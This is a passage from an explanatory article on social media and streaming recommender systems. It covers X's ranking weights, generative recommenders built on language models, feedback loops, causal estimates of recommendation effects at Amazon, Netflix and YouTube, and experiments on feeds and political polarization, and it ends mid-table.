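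These rules can easily reverse the order of two posts. With X's August weights, post A has a value of 0.15 and post B has a value of 0.225. If A is an original post from someone the user follows and B comes from a stranger, B's value falls to 0.169, which still beats A. If B is also the stranger's second post in the pool, its value falls to 0.105 and A goes first. Original posts by people who follow each other get a reply weight of 20 instead of 5, which would raise A's value to 0.30 and put it ahead of B in either case.

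The system also promotes posts by little-known authors. In August it could lift one post at a time to about the 15th or 16th position, if the author had fewer than 1,000 followers and fewer than 1,000 people had seen the post. Mick found that by December, authors with up to 50,000 followers could benefit, but only among users who read the post's language. Another step favors posts that differ from one another, which gives up some value for variety. Meta says Instagram's system similarly tries to balance types of content.

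A separate set of rules then determines whether each selected post can appear. JOPR found 26 extra checks for posts by accounts the user doesn't follow. Some of these rely on spam detectors that are set to catch as much spam as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. A false alarm matters less for a stranger's post than for one the user has asked to receive. This can confuse authors, because a post may reach all their followers and still be left out of everyone else's recommendations. X now lets some users download a summary of the labels on their accounts and posts. The company's stated aim, quoted by Social Media Today, is for people to judge for themselves "whether a platform is limiting their reach".

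Advertising can change the order one last time. By default, X separates posts that are safe for advertisers from the rest and may move posts so that each ad appears next to suitable ones.

### Recommenders built on language models

Phoenix uses the structure of a language model but keeps the older sequence of gathering, predicting and weighting. Other companies have changed that sequence. A language model produces text by predicting one word after another, and it can recommend videos the same way if each video is represented by something like a word.

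*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for YouTube. The researchers give every video a short series of codes based on its content, so similar videos have similar codes. They then train an existing language model on those codes and on people's viewing histories until it can write the codes of videos a user might watch next. This replaces the search for matching lists of numbers in the gathering stage. Because the codes come from the content, a new video has meaningful codes before anyone has watched it.

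*OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and combines gathering and ranking in one model. The model, which the Chinese video app Kuaishou uses, generates a whole list of videos, so its choice of each video can depend on the others. A second model, trained on users' past behavior, estimates how well a user would respond to different lists, and further training pushes the first model toward the lists with the best estimates. Kuaishou's users spent 1.6% more time watching as a result.

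In a system like this, people still have to decide which responses the second model should reward, and by how much. These weights are applied during training instead of in a formula that adds up weighted probabilities for each request, so they are harder to see and slower to change. X can raise the weight of a reply in a settings file, but a company that wants a generator to favor replies may have to train it again.

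Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, raised a similar concern about X's move to a transformer. He judged the January 2026 code less transparent than it first appeared, because a learned model now controls the selection, whereas earlier versions showed some of X's preferences directly. X has since published the model's weights, which partly answers his objection, but the weights don't show why the model predicts that one person will reply to a post and another will ignore it.

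X also uses language models to analyze the content of posts, both to detect spam and to sort posts by topic. The resulting labels can affect which posts the recommender shows.

### How past rankings shape later ones

The ranking model learns from how users responded to earlier feeds. Each time a post appears, the system can record the user's history, the post, and whether the user liked it, replied or scrolled past. These records become training examples, and Twitter's 2023 network trained on such examples continuously. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues that the data usually matter more than the code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will tend to behave more alike than one algorithm trained separately on two different datasets.

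A feed collects training examples only from the posts it shows. Suppose a user would like 10% of posts about chess and 10% of posts about gardening. From a few early examples, the model estimates 12% for chess and 8% for gardening. The feed has room for only one of them, so it shows chess. A thousand posts later, the estimate for chess has settled at the correct 10%, but the estimate for gardening is still 8% because no new examples have arrived. The feed keeps showing chess, although the user likes both equally.

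The obvious remedy is to show some posts that score too low to be chosen, in order to learn about them. X does this to a limited extent by raising the scores of posts from little-known authors. Its code also includes an option to choose low-scoring posts partly at random, but this was off by default in August. In 2016, YouTube's engineers instead trained the gathering network on everything people watched, including videos on other websites, rather than only on videos YouTube had recommended. They explained that it would otherwise have been hard for new videos to appear in recommendations. They also used the same number of examples for every user, so that the heaviest viewers would not dominate what the network learned.

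A user's actions can also change the feed without any new training. Recent likes and replies are part of the model's input, so a reply in the morning can affect which posts the system gathers in the afternoon. Measuring how much of people's viewing results from all this requires experiments, since no one can determine it from the code.

Feedback makes the effect of any single change hard to predict. In 2023, Twitter multiplied the ranking scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned against concluding that those tweets reached two to four times as many people. A higher position brings a tweet more responses, which feed into later predictions, so the increase in reach could have been smaller or larger.

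People can also try to exploit the loop by sharing a link to a post in a group chat, then opening and reporting it together to push it out of other people's feeds. Antipov explains that, to prevent this, the ranking counts a person's negative response only if the post appeared in their home feed. JOPR cautions that such reports could still affect X's moderation or other systems.

A simpler way to get a post ranked higher is to ask readers for a response that has a high weight. In November 2026 X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description of the reply label, the ranking does not count predicted replies to posts with that label. Mick found in December that the system looks up these labels for the top 200 candidate posts while it builds a feed. However, one switch was missing from the public code, so the penalty may not have been active yet.

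### Who decides what

At X, as at Meta, staff make the general choices in advance and the system works out the order of each feed. X's guide emphasizes the model's role and says the company has removed "most heuristics", or rules of thumb. That description fits the system's predictions better than the rest of the system. A person chose to reduce the value of strangers' posts by a quarter, and another number sets how much weight variety gets. Musk decides some changes personally, or at least announces them. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two from October 2026.

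Legislators, outside programmers and users also have some influence over what X recommends. JOPR found a filter that X had added to comply with Brazilian law during the country's 2026 elections. Outside programmers can propose changes to the code, and X's head of product, Keith Coleman, said the company would consider them, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Users can mute words, block accounts and press "Not interested".

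Twitter's system ran about 5 billion times a day in 2023, usually in under 1.5 seconds, so nobody could review each feed. Checking every result for even one second would have required about 174,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Staff can instead compare averages across large groups of users, but a change to the reply weight might look good on average and still make many individual feeds worse.

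People are therefore directly responsible for only part of what determines a post's position. If a user asked why post B came before post A, X could show that B scored 0.225 and A scored 0.15, and name whoever set the reply weight at 5. X would find it much harder to explain why the model gave B a 4% chance of a reply, because that number comes from patterns in a very large number of earlier responses.

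X has published a small trained model and artificial data, so anyone can run a version of its feed ranking. But people outside the company would need the full production model and a user's private history to reproduce that user's feed or confirm that the published weights produced it.

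## How much of what people watch is due to the recommender?

Discussions of recommenders often say that recommendations drive 70% of viewing time on YouTube and 80% on Netflix. Both figures come from the companies themselves and are years old. They describe how people reached a video, not how much the recommender changed what they watched.

### Where the 70% and the 80% come from

The YouTube figure comes from a talk that Neal Mohan, the company's chief product officer, gave at the CES technology trade show in Las Vegas on January 10, 2018. CNET's *YouTube's AI is the puppet master over most of what you watch* (2018) reported that AI-driven recommendations accounted for more than 70% of viewing time. CNET had first published a different number and corrected it the same afternoon. CBS News' *CES* (2018), a copy of the report, still says more than 75%. Cheddar reported 70% of "viewed content",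 which could be a different quantity, since one long video can take as much time as many short ones. CNET's report doesn't explain how YouTube counted, or whether videos that play automatically after another count as recommended.

In 2012, Netflix attributed 75% of viewing to its recommender. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who both worked at the company, wrote in *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015) that the recommender "influences choice for about 80% of hours streamed" and that the other 20% came from search. One of the algorithms they describe orders the "Continue Watching" row. So if someone searches for a series that a friend has praised, then resumes it from that row every evening for a month, nearly all of those hours seem to count toward the recommender's 80%.

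*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) credits recommendations with about 80% of the 97 billion hours that people watched on Netflix in the first half of 2026. The 80% figure still comes from the 2015 article.

### Why a share of traffic is not an effect

Suppose someone watches ten hours of television a week and reaches eight of them through recommendations. Without recommendations, this person would watch seven hours, four of the same programs and three of different ones. The recommender's share of viewing is 80%, but it adds only three hours, or 30% of the total. It has a larger effect on the choice of programs, because six of the ten hours go to programs the person would not otherwise have watched.

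The traffic share isn't enough to work out either of the other two numbers. It would still be 80% if the person would have found every one of those programs by searching. Similarly, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that in Netflix's tests, many changes to the algorithms lead people to use one part of the service more without changing total viewing, sometimes because the extra hours come from other parts of the service.

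### How many recommended clicks would have happened anyway?

*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) was an early demonstration that a recommender can cause far fewer page views than come through its recommendations. In the paper's example, someone looking at winter gloves on Amazon notices a recommended hat and clicks on it. A traffic count includes that page view in the recommender's total. But people who need gloves often need a hat too, and this shopper might have searched for one a minute later.

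Researchers used the browsing records of 2.1 million people who agreed to share them through a Microsoft browser toolbar between September 2013 and May 2014. Clicks on recommendations made up about 30% of visits to Amazon product pages. To find out how many of those clicks the recommendations had caused, the researchers looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped to at least five times its usual level, as might happen after an author appears on television. They kept only cases where few additional people went directly to the products recommended on the surging product's page. Interest in the recommended products had apparently not changed in those cases, so any additional clicks on them must have come from people who saw the recommendation only because of the surge.

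Suppose a book's page normally gets 100 visits a day, and 12 of those visitors click on a recommended book. One day, 1,000 additional people visit, and there are 30 additional clicks. The rate at which the recommendation creates clicks is then

30 / 1,000 = 3%.

On a normal day, that rate would produce only 3 clicks from 100 visits. The other 9 of the 12 clicks probably came from people who were already interested in the second book. These numbers are invented, but they match the study's main results, which were a rate of about 3% and about a quarter of clicks caused by the recommendations. The researchers conclude that at least 75% of the clicks would have happened without the recommendations. They say "at least" because the calculation applies the 3% rate to every ordinary visitor, including those who would have looked for the second product anyway.

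The researchers acknowledge that people who arrive in a surge may differ from regular visitors. If they come out of curiosity and leave quickly, they will click less, and the estimate will be too low. The study also covers only one of Amazon's lists, "Customers who bought this also bought".

A randomized trial from 2012, cited by Sharma and colleagues, gives some support. A Latin American shopping site randomly assigned 600,000 users to see recommendations or not for a month, and the recommendations raised page views per user by 5 to 9%. If a quarter of Amazon's recommendation clicks were causal, recommendations would account for 7.5% of its page views (0.25 × 30%), which is similar to the increase in the trial and far below 30%.

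### Netflix compared with simpler recommenders

Netflix's home page, like a feed, would be nearly empty without recommendations, so researchers compare its recommender with simpler ones. Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026) describes a model for making this comparison, which Guy Aridor, a marketing professor at Northwestern University, built with data scientists at Netflix.

In the model, a person chooses each day between all the titles on Netflix and watching nothing. Every title has a weight that depends on how well it fits the person's taste, judging by what they have watched before. A recommendation increases the weight, by an amount that depends on where the title appears on the page. If watching nothing has a weight of 1, the chance of choosing title *j* is

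P(j) = wⱼ / (1 + Σ w),

where Σ w is the sum of the weights of all titles. Suppose there are only two films, each with a weight of 0.5. The person watches each with a probability of 25% and watches nothing with a probability of 50%. If a recommendation doubles the first film's weight to 1, its probability rises to 40%, the second film's falls to 20%, and the probability of watching nothing falls to 40%. The first film gains 15 points, but 5 of them come from the other film, so total viewing rises by only 10.

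Taste is hard to separate from the effect of a recommendation because Netflix recommends a title to the people who are most likely to watch it anyway. To learn about its users, Netflix deliberately adds randomness to its recommendations, so two people with the same viewing history may see different titles. The researchers can use this randomness to attribute the difference in what they watch to the recommendations. They fitted their model to about 2 million American users over 35 days in early 2025, then checked it against a separate experiment that showed some kinds of titles more often and others less often. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what people did.

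The researchers used the fitted model to simulate replacing Netflix's recommender with each of three alternatives. The first was matrix factorization, which finds patterns in which users like which titles and was close to the state of the art ten years earlier. The second showed everyone the most popular titles, and the third picked titles at random.

| Replacement for the current system | Chance of watching something on a given day | Concentration of viewing |
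|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Concentration here is the sum of all titles' squared shares of viewing, so it is high when a few titles get most of the audience. The two columns show the two effects from the example of the ten-hour viewer. Going back to matrix factorization would change what people watch on Netflix a good deal but barely change whether they watch it.

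The researchers also asked why people are so much more likely to watch a title Netflix recommends to them than an average user is to watch it unprompted. About 51% of that gap exists before any recommendation, because Netflix picks people who already like that sort of title. Another 7% is the effect that recommending the title would have on any user. The remaining 42% arises because the people Netflix picks respond more strongly to the recommendation than others would. The recommendation therefore accounts for about half of the gap, a more favorable result for the recommender than Amazon's.

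None of the simulations shows Netflix without a recommender. In all of them, users see the same number of recommended titles in the same prominent places, and every recommended title gets the increase in weight, even a random one. The 12% is therefore the value of tailoring the list to each person instead of showing everyone the hits. If Netflix offered only a search box and an alphabetical catalog, people might rely on friends and reviews, or give up. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, having looked at 10 to 20 titles. The loss from removing recommendations could well be larger than 16%, but we can't estimate it with a model of people who all had recommendations in front of them.

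Even for the simpler recommenders, the estimated losses may be too small. The model assumes that people would trust random suggestions as much as they now trust Netflix's, but their trust would probably fade within weeks. Thirty-five days is also too short to show who cancels. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt estimated in 2015 that personalization and recommendations together saved Netflix more than $1 billion a year, largely because fewer subscribers left.

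### Two months of improvements to Netflix's recommender

Aridor, Chou and colleagues, all Netflix employees at the time, studied an experiment instead of a simulation. It involved 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days, from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start. The other received each improvement as Netflix released it, as most customers did.

The improvements raised viewing time by 0.37%, or about 13 seconds per hour. People watched on 0.21% more days and played 1.2% more different titles. These effects are tiny, but they come from only two months of engineering. Aridor and colleagues note that 0.21% is about 5% of the 4% gain over matrix factorization, a gain that took ten years to achieve.

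In the experiment, viewing changed less than recommendations did. The concentration of recommendations fell by 5.7%, while the concentration of plays fell by only 1.2%. A likely reason is that people also search for titles and continue series they have already started, and a new ranking does little to alter either habit. The most popular 5% of titles lost some of their share to moderately popular ones, while the less popular half of the catalog kept about the same share. This shift was a side effect of Netflix's engineers trying to get people to play and like more of what the system recommended.

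People watched more titles for at least half an hour (or to the end, if shorter), but these made up a slightly smaller share of the titles they started. The researchers suggest that better recommendations led people to start some more titles they only moderately wanted to see.

### Being shown a film and being told to watch it

A recommendation brings a title to someone's attention and signals that they will probably like it. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) separated these two effects in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, using an experiment on MovieLens, the film recommendation site whose ratings Rakova and Chowdhury used to measure the barrier to exit. MovieLens is noncommercial and doesn't show films itself, so it gains nothing by steering people toward one film or another.

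For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and split them at random into three groups of 250. The site could recommend films from the first group. It showed films from the second group only in a survey, which displayed the title and poster and asked how much the user expected to like the film. It did not recommend films from the third group or include them in the survey. About 1,000 users took part for up to six months in 2021.

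Users watched 1.2% of the films in the third group that were comparable to those the site had shown or recommended. Exposure in the survey raised this share by 0.2 percentage points, and recommendation raised it by a further 1.8 points, to 3.2%. On these figures, exposure accounts for a tenth of the total effect.

That split depends on how the researchers counted viewing. When they counted every film that a user rated during the study, exposure added 1.1 points and recommendation a further 1.3, so exposure accounted for almost half of the combined increase. The figures in the previous paragraph come from a stricter count, which is meant to leave out films that people had seen earlier but rated during the study. The stricter count seems more believable because the survey asked users to rate any film they had already seen, which would inflate the effect of exposure in the broader count.

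Other results also suggest that recommendations work partly by informing people. A recommendation raised the chance that a user would open the film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a base of 1.2%, while exposure alone had no effect. Recommendations also made users more certain of how much they would like a film, but only if they had been very unsure beforehand. Part of the difference may simply be due to placement, since recommended films appeared at the top of the home page and users may have seen them more often than the films in the survey.

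By the stricter count, 2.0 of the 3.2 points, or about 60% of the viewing of recommended films, would not have happened without the experiment's recommendations and surveys. On Amazon, the figure was at most 25%. The gap makes sense if most Amazon visitors know what they want to buy, while MovieLens users visit the site because they don't know what to watch. But the MovieLens result is about which films people chose. They may not have watched more films in total, and the experiment couldn't test this because every user received recommendations. If recommended films replaced some from the third group, the 60% is somewhat too high.

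### Separating YouTube's recommendations from users' choices

The public debate about YouTube has focused more on whether its recommender leads people to extreme political videos than on how much they watch. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, using automated accounts that copied real people's viewing. The viewing histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen recorded in 2021 and 2022.

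For each of 125 viewing histories, four accounts watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. The first account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three only followed recommendations. One always watched the top video in the sidebar, another picked at random from the sidebar, and the last picked at random from the home page. The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel.

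The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The difference was small for people who mostly watched centrist channels and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels, whom the researchers had deliberately oversampled because they were rare. People who had just watched several far-right videos in a row also then watched more partisan material than the accounts that followed recommendations from the same point. The researchers conclude that such runs reflect a change in what the person wants rather than an overreaction by the algorithm.

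This is good evidence that someone who passively accepted YouTube's suggestions in early 2023 would, on average, have drifted toward the center, but weaker evidence about how much of people's viewing was due to their own preferences. Hosseinmardi and colleagues define preference as the gap between what the real person watched and what the recommendation-following account watched. But the recommender had suggested some of the videos in the real people's histories. Suppose the sidebar offers 29 moderate videos and one extreme one, and a person clicks on the extreme one. An account that picks at random will nearly always get a moderate video, so the click counts as the person's preference, even though the person might never have found that video without the recommendation.

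Settling that would require an experiment that includes a group of people who use YouTube with no recommendations at all. The study was also done after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend less borderline content, so its results don't cover earlier years. The accounts also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days. Whether watching partisan videos changes anyone's opinions is a separate question.

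### Can users overrule the recommender?

People unhappy with their recommendations can try to change them by watching other things. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested how long this takes. They trained accounts on 30 or 120 videos from the histories of people who watched a lot of far-right content, then switched the accounts to the history of someone who watched moderate channels.

Far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar after an account watched 30 to 40 moderate ones, whether it had watched 30 or 120 videos beforehand. The home page adapted more slowly. Its average leaning became roughly neutral after about 30 videos, but a few far-right recommendations still appeared after 90, and the effect of the longer history took longer to fade.

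This is a more direct measurement than the barrier to exit, because the researchers chose when the change happened, rather than having to infer from ratings when a person's tastes changed. It also shows that the effort to escape can differ between two parts of the same website. But the accounts had an advantage over people, because they watched the moderate videos without being tempted by the recommendations still on the home page. A person trying to give up a certain kind of video has to ignore those recommendations for as long as they last, and each lapse gives the system more evidence of the old interest.

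A more drastic method is to delete the watch history. The researchers reused their accounts for several experiments and cleared the history in between. Afterward, they found no trace of the earlier topics in the recommendations, which looked much like those in a private browsing window. So YouTube's users did have a control that worked, but it also removed the recommendations they liked.

Buttons such as "Not interested" are meant to be more precise, and the same design would be a good way to test them. Two accounts would watch the same videos, but only one would press the button whenever a certain kind of video appeared. The difference between their later recommendations would be the button's effect. Comparing one account's recommendations before and after would be less reliable, because they would have changed anyway.

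Users can also search instead of choosing from recommendations, but Netflix uses algorithms in its search results too. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt explain that people often search for titles Netflix doesn't have, and the service then recommends alternatives. Someone who has typed only "fren" may see French films, because one algorithm predicts what the person is looking for and another picks videos to match.

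How much control users have depends on what the company is trying to improve. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write that customers ask for as much choice as possible and comprehensive search and navigation tools, but that a few compelling choices, simply presented, work better. Netflix judged what worked by how much people watched and whether they kept their subscriptions. By that standard, a new control that many users wanted would not count as an improvement if it changed neither.

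## Do feed algorithms change what people believe?

People can read and watch different things without changing their minds, so experiments on feeds have to measure opinions as well as exposure. Many also measure affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the opposing one. Researchers usually measure this with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

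### Switching off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment, which ran from late September to late December 2020, around the US presidential election. Working with Meta, the researchers moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users who had consented from the ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first.

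These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet their political knowledge, views on issues and feelings about the parties did not differ measurably from those of people who kept the ranked feed.

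The study could reliably detect a change in affective polarization as small as about 0.03 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 51st percentile. The experiment is strong evidence against a large effect within three months, but it doesn't rule out a smaller or slower one.

A companion experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. According to the science news site Scimex, this cut the share of political news by more than half and the amount of content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Polarization again did not change significantly, but participants knew less about the news afterward.

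Meta's involvement raised questions about the research's independence. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons. The academic lead authors had the final say over the papers' content.

### The emergency changes of 2020

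Facebook's ranked feed, the baseline for the whole experiment, changed during the experiment, and the academics did not control it. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using other data from Meta, they estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%.

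Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Suppose the chronological feed contained 100 such posts and the ranked feed 59. If the emergency changes had reduced the ranked feed's number by 24%, it would otherwise have been

59 / 0.76 = 78,

and the ranked feed would have had only 22% fewer untrustworthy posts. On this calculation, the emergency changes account for almost half of the reported difference. The true share could be quite different, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the emergency changes overlapped with only part of the experiment.

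*Science* published the original article, the criticism and a reply from the original researchers, who had already cautioned in their article that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Meta said it had been forthcoming about the emergency changes, according to Courthouse News. Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely.

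The criticism mainly weakens the claim that Facebook's ranking normally shields users from misinformation. It weakens the finding about attitudes less, because the emergency changes probably made the two feeds differ more in how much misinformation they showed, and attitudes still didn't change. But if the emergency changes also removed partisan posts from the ranked feed, they may have hidden a polarizing effect that the ranking normally has.

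### Switching the algorithm on and off on X

Ranked feeds were the default on Facebook and Instagram, so the Meta study mostly tested what happens when people who are used to an algorithm lose it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested what happens when people who don't use an algorithmic feed start using one, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They didn't need the company's help because X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following".

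The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 3,759 had previously used the algorithmic feed and 1,206 the chronological. Some participants therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they had. About 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

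The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Considers investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows any conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

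Switching the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. It also made them more likely to object to the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. An index combining all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

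Switching the algorithm off changed the same index by 0.02 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A small sample can't explain this, since this half of the experiment had three times as many participants as the other.

Seven weeks after switching the algorithm on, people gave much the same answers as those who had been using it all along. We would expect this if the algorithm has most of its effect early and the effect then lasts. But the comparison is only suggestive, because people had chosen their original feeds themselves. Those who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, and more of them were white and had been to college.

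### Why the effect might last

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the effect lasts because of the accounts people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts by news organizations were 58% less common.

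People who switched the algorithm on also started to follow more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. The two groups' feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment. If a user follows an activist they found through the algorithm, that activist's posts keep appearing after the user goes back to the chronological "Following" view. Someone who switches the algorithm off after years of using it still follows the accounts they added because of it.

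This is probably only part of the explanation. The share of people who followed any conservative account rose by 3.7 points, but anti-Zelensky sentiment rose by 7.4. Some people who already followed one conservative account may have added others, but some probably changed their minds because of posts by people they never followed. Opinions can also last without reminders, so someone who became convinced in July that an investigation was unfair may still think so in September, whatever is in their feed.

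Personality could matter too. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who deliberately choose a chronological feed may want more control and may respond differently to the same posts. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured.

They find some support for their explanation in experiments that paid people to leave Facebook, which removes the posts of followed accounts as well as the ranking. One experiment in 2018 reduced political polarization. Another in 2020 reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but that result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

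### What stayed the same on X

Neither switch changed which party people identified with, how they felt about the two parties, or how satisfied they were with their lives. The change in opinions appears to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. The sample was too small to be sure, but this pattern suggests the algorithm mostly persuaded people already open to conservative arguments.

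This may also be why partisanship didn't change, since a Republican who comes to care more about immigration is still a Republican. Gauthier and colleagues add that party loyalty is harder to shift in a few weeks than a view on a current event.

The experiment took place about a year before Musk endorsed Trump, and X has since replaced its ranking model, so the size of the effect, and perhaps even its direction, could be different now.

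### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching from a ranked feed to a chronological one changes the mix of news, entertainment, and posts from friends and strangers all at once. To isolate one factor, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only the position or number of hostile political posts in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the work in 2025 under a different title.

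In the summer of 2024, 1,256 X users completed the experiment. They installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed each time they opened X. A language model then checked every political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the opposing party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up about 11% of an average participant's feed.

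After three days of normal use, the extension changed the feeds for a week. In one experiment, it pushed hostile posts far down, reducing the number people saw by 91%. In another, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds that matched the user's own politics, raising the number by 23%. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds the extension left unchanged.

People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer toward the opposing party on the feeling thermometer, and people who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. In surveys shown in the feed, the first group also reported less anger and sadness and the second group reported more, but these differences were no longer significant in the final survey. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect of the extension, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers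 wanted.

The experiment shows the direction of these effects much more clearly than their size. The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Participants answered the final survey the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. They also had unusually political feeds. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalizing from the most heated phase of an election.

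### A six-month trial on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same method for much longer. Its extension changed the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X users from September 2024 to February 2025. The final sample was 9,386 people, including a control group whose feeds stayed the same. Each of the others received one of five new rankings, designed to promote posts that might reduce conflict between groups. One ranking moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insulting ones down. Another added articles from 95 credible news sources with a range of political views.

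Affective polarization fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across all five rankings. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees because they felt warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own. Stray and colleagues compare this with the rise in American polarization, which has averaged about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades. By that measure, the new rankings reversed about two and a half years of that rise.

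The researchers had chosen ten main outcomes in advance, and three of them changed significantly. If the rankings had no effect and the ten tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one result passing the usual 5% threshold, but only about a 1% chance of three or more passing. The rankings therefore probably had some effect, although the result for polarization alone is less certain. Support for political violence, empathy for the other party and knowledge of the news did not change significantly, even among people who received extra news.

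Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent about 20 seconds less per day on Facebook but about 20 seconds more on X, so a less polarizing feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

The average effect on polarization is slightly smaller than the smallest effect the Meta study could reliably detect. The two studies didn't use identical measures, but the Meta study could easily have missed an effect of this size. The extension worked only on computers. Participants still got the ordinary feed on their phones, where most people use social media, so the effect might be larger if a platform adopted the new rankings everywhere.

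### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested video recommendations in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, using a website that looked like YouTube and contained real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Across four experiments, 8,883 people watched for an average of about 23 minutes.

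In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. Half the participants got two recommendations that agreed with the video they had just watched and two that disagreed. The others got three that agreed and one that disagreed, which imitates a "filter bubble", a feed that mostly repeats views a person has already seen.

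The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their attitudes. In most groups, the researchers found no significant difference. The exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations made conservatives' views of the minimum wage 0.03 points more conservative on a scale from 0 to 1. For moderates who had started with a conservative video, the difference was 0.05.

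The difference in what people watched was also quite small. Suppose someone picks at random from the slanted recommendations. The first choice has a 75% chance of agreeing with the opening video. But the slant depends on the last video watched, so one choice from the other side reverses it. The chance of agreeing with the opening video on the second choice is therefore

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%.

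It falls to about 56% on the third choice and 53% on the fourth. The average is 62%, compared with 50% for balanced recommendations. That 12-point difference amounts to about half a video over four choices. Conservatives' actual choices shifted by 12 points and liberals' by 6.

The researchers randomly assigned moderates to start with a liberal or a conservative video, and this opening video affected their attitudes more than the algorithm did. The estimated difference in attitudes between the two groups was two or three times the smallest effect of the algorithm that the experiments could reliably detect. So the videos could persuade people, but in one short session the slanted recommendations didn't change what people watched enough to have much effect on their views.

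A fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations become more and more extreme. The researchers found no such trend in YouTube's real recommendations, so they made sequences of videos that did become more extreme and assigned people to watch them. Overall, they concluded that more extreme recommendations produced only minimal changes in attitudes. They emphasized that the experiments can't rule out effects over months or years, or among a small number of vulnerable people.

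### How these results fit together

The experiments tested quite different changes, as the table shows.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Participants | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
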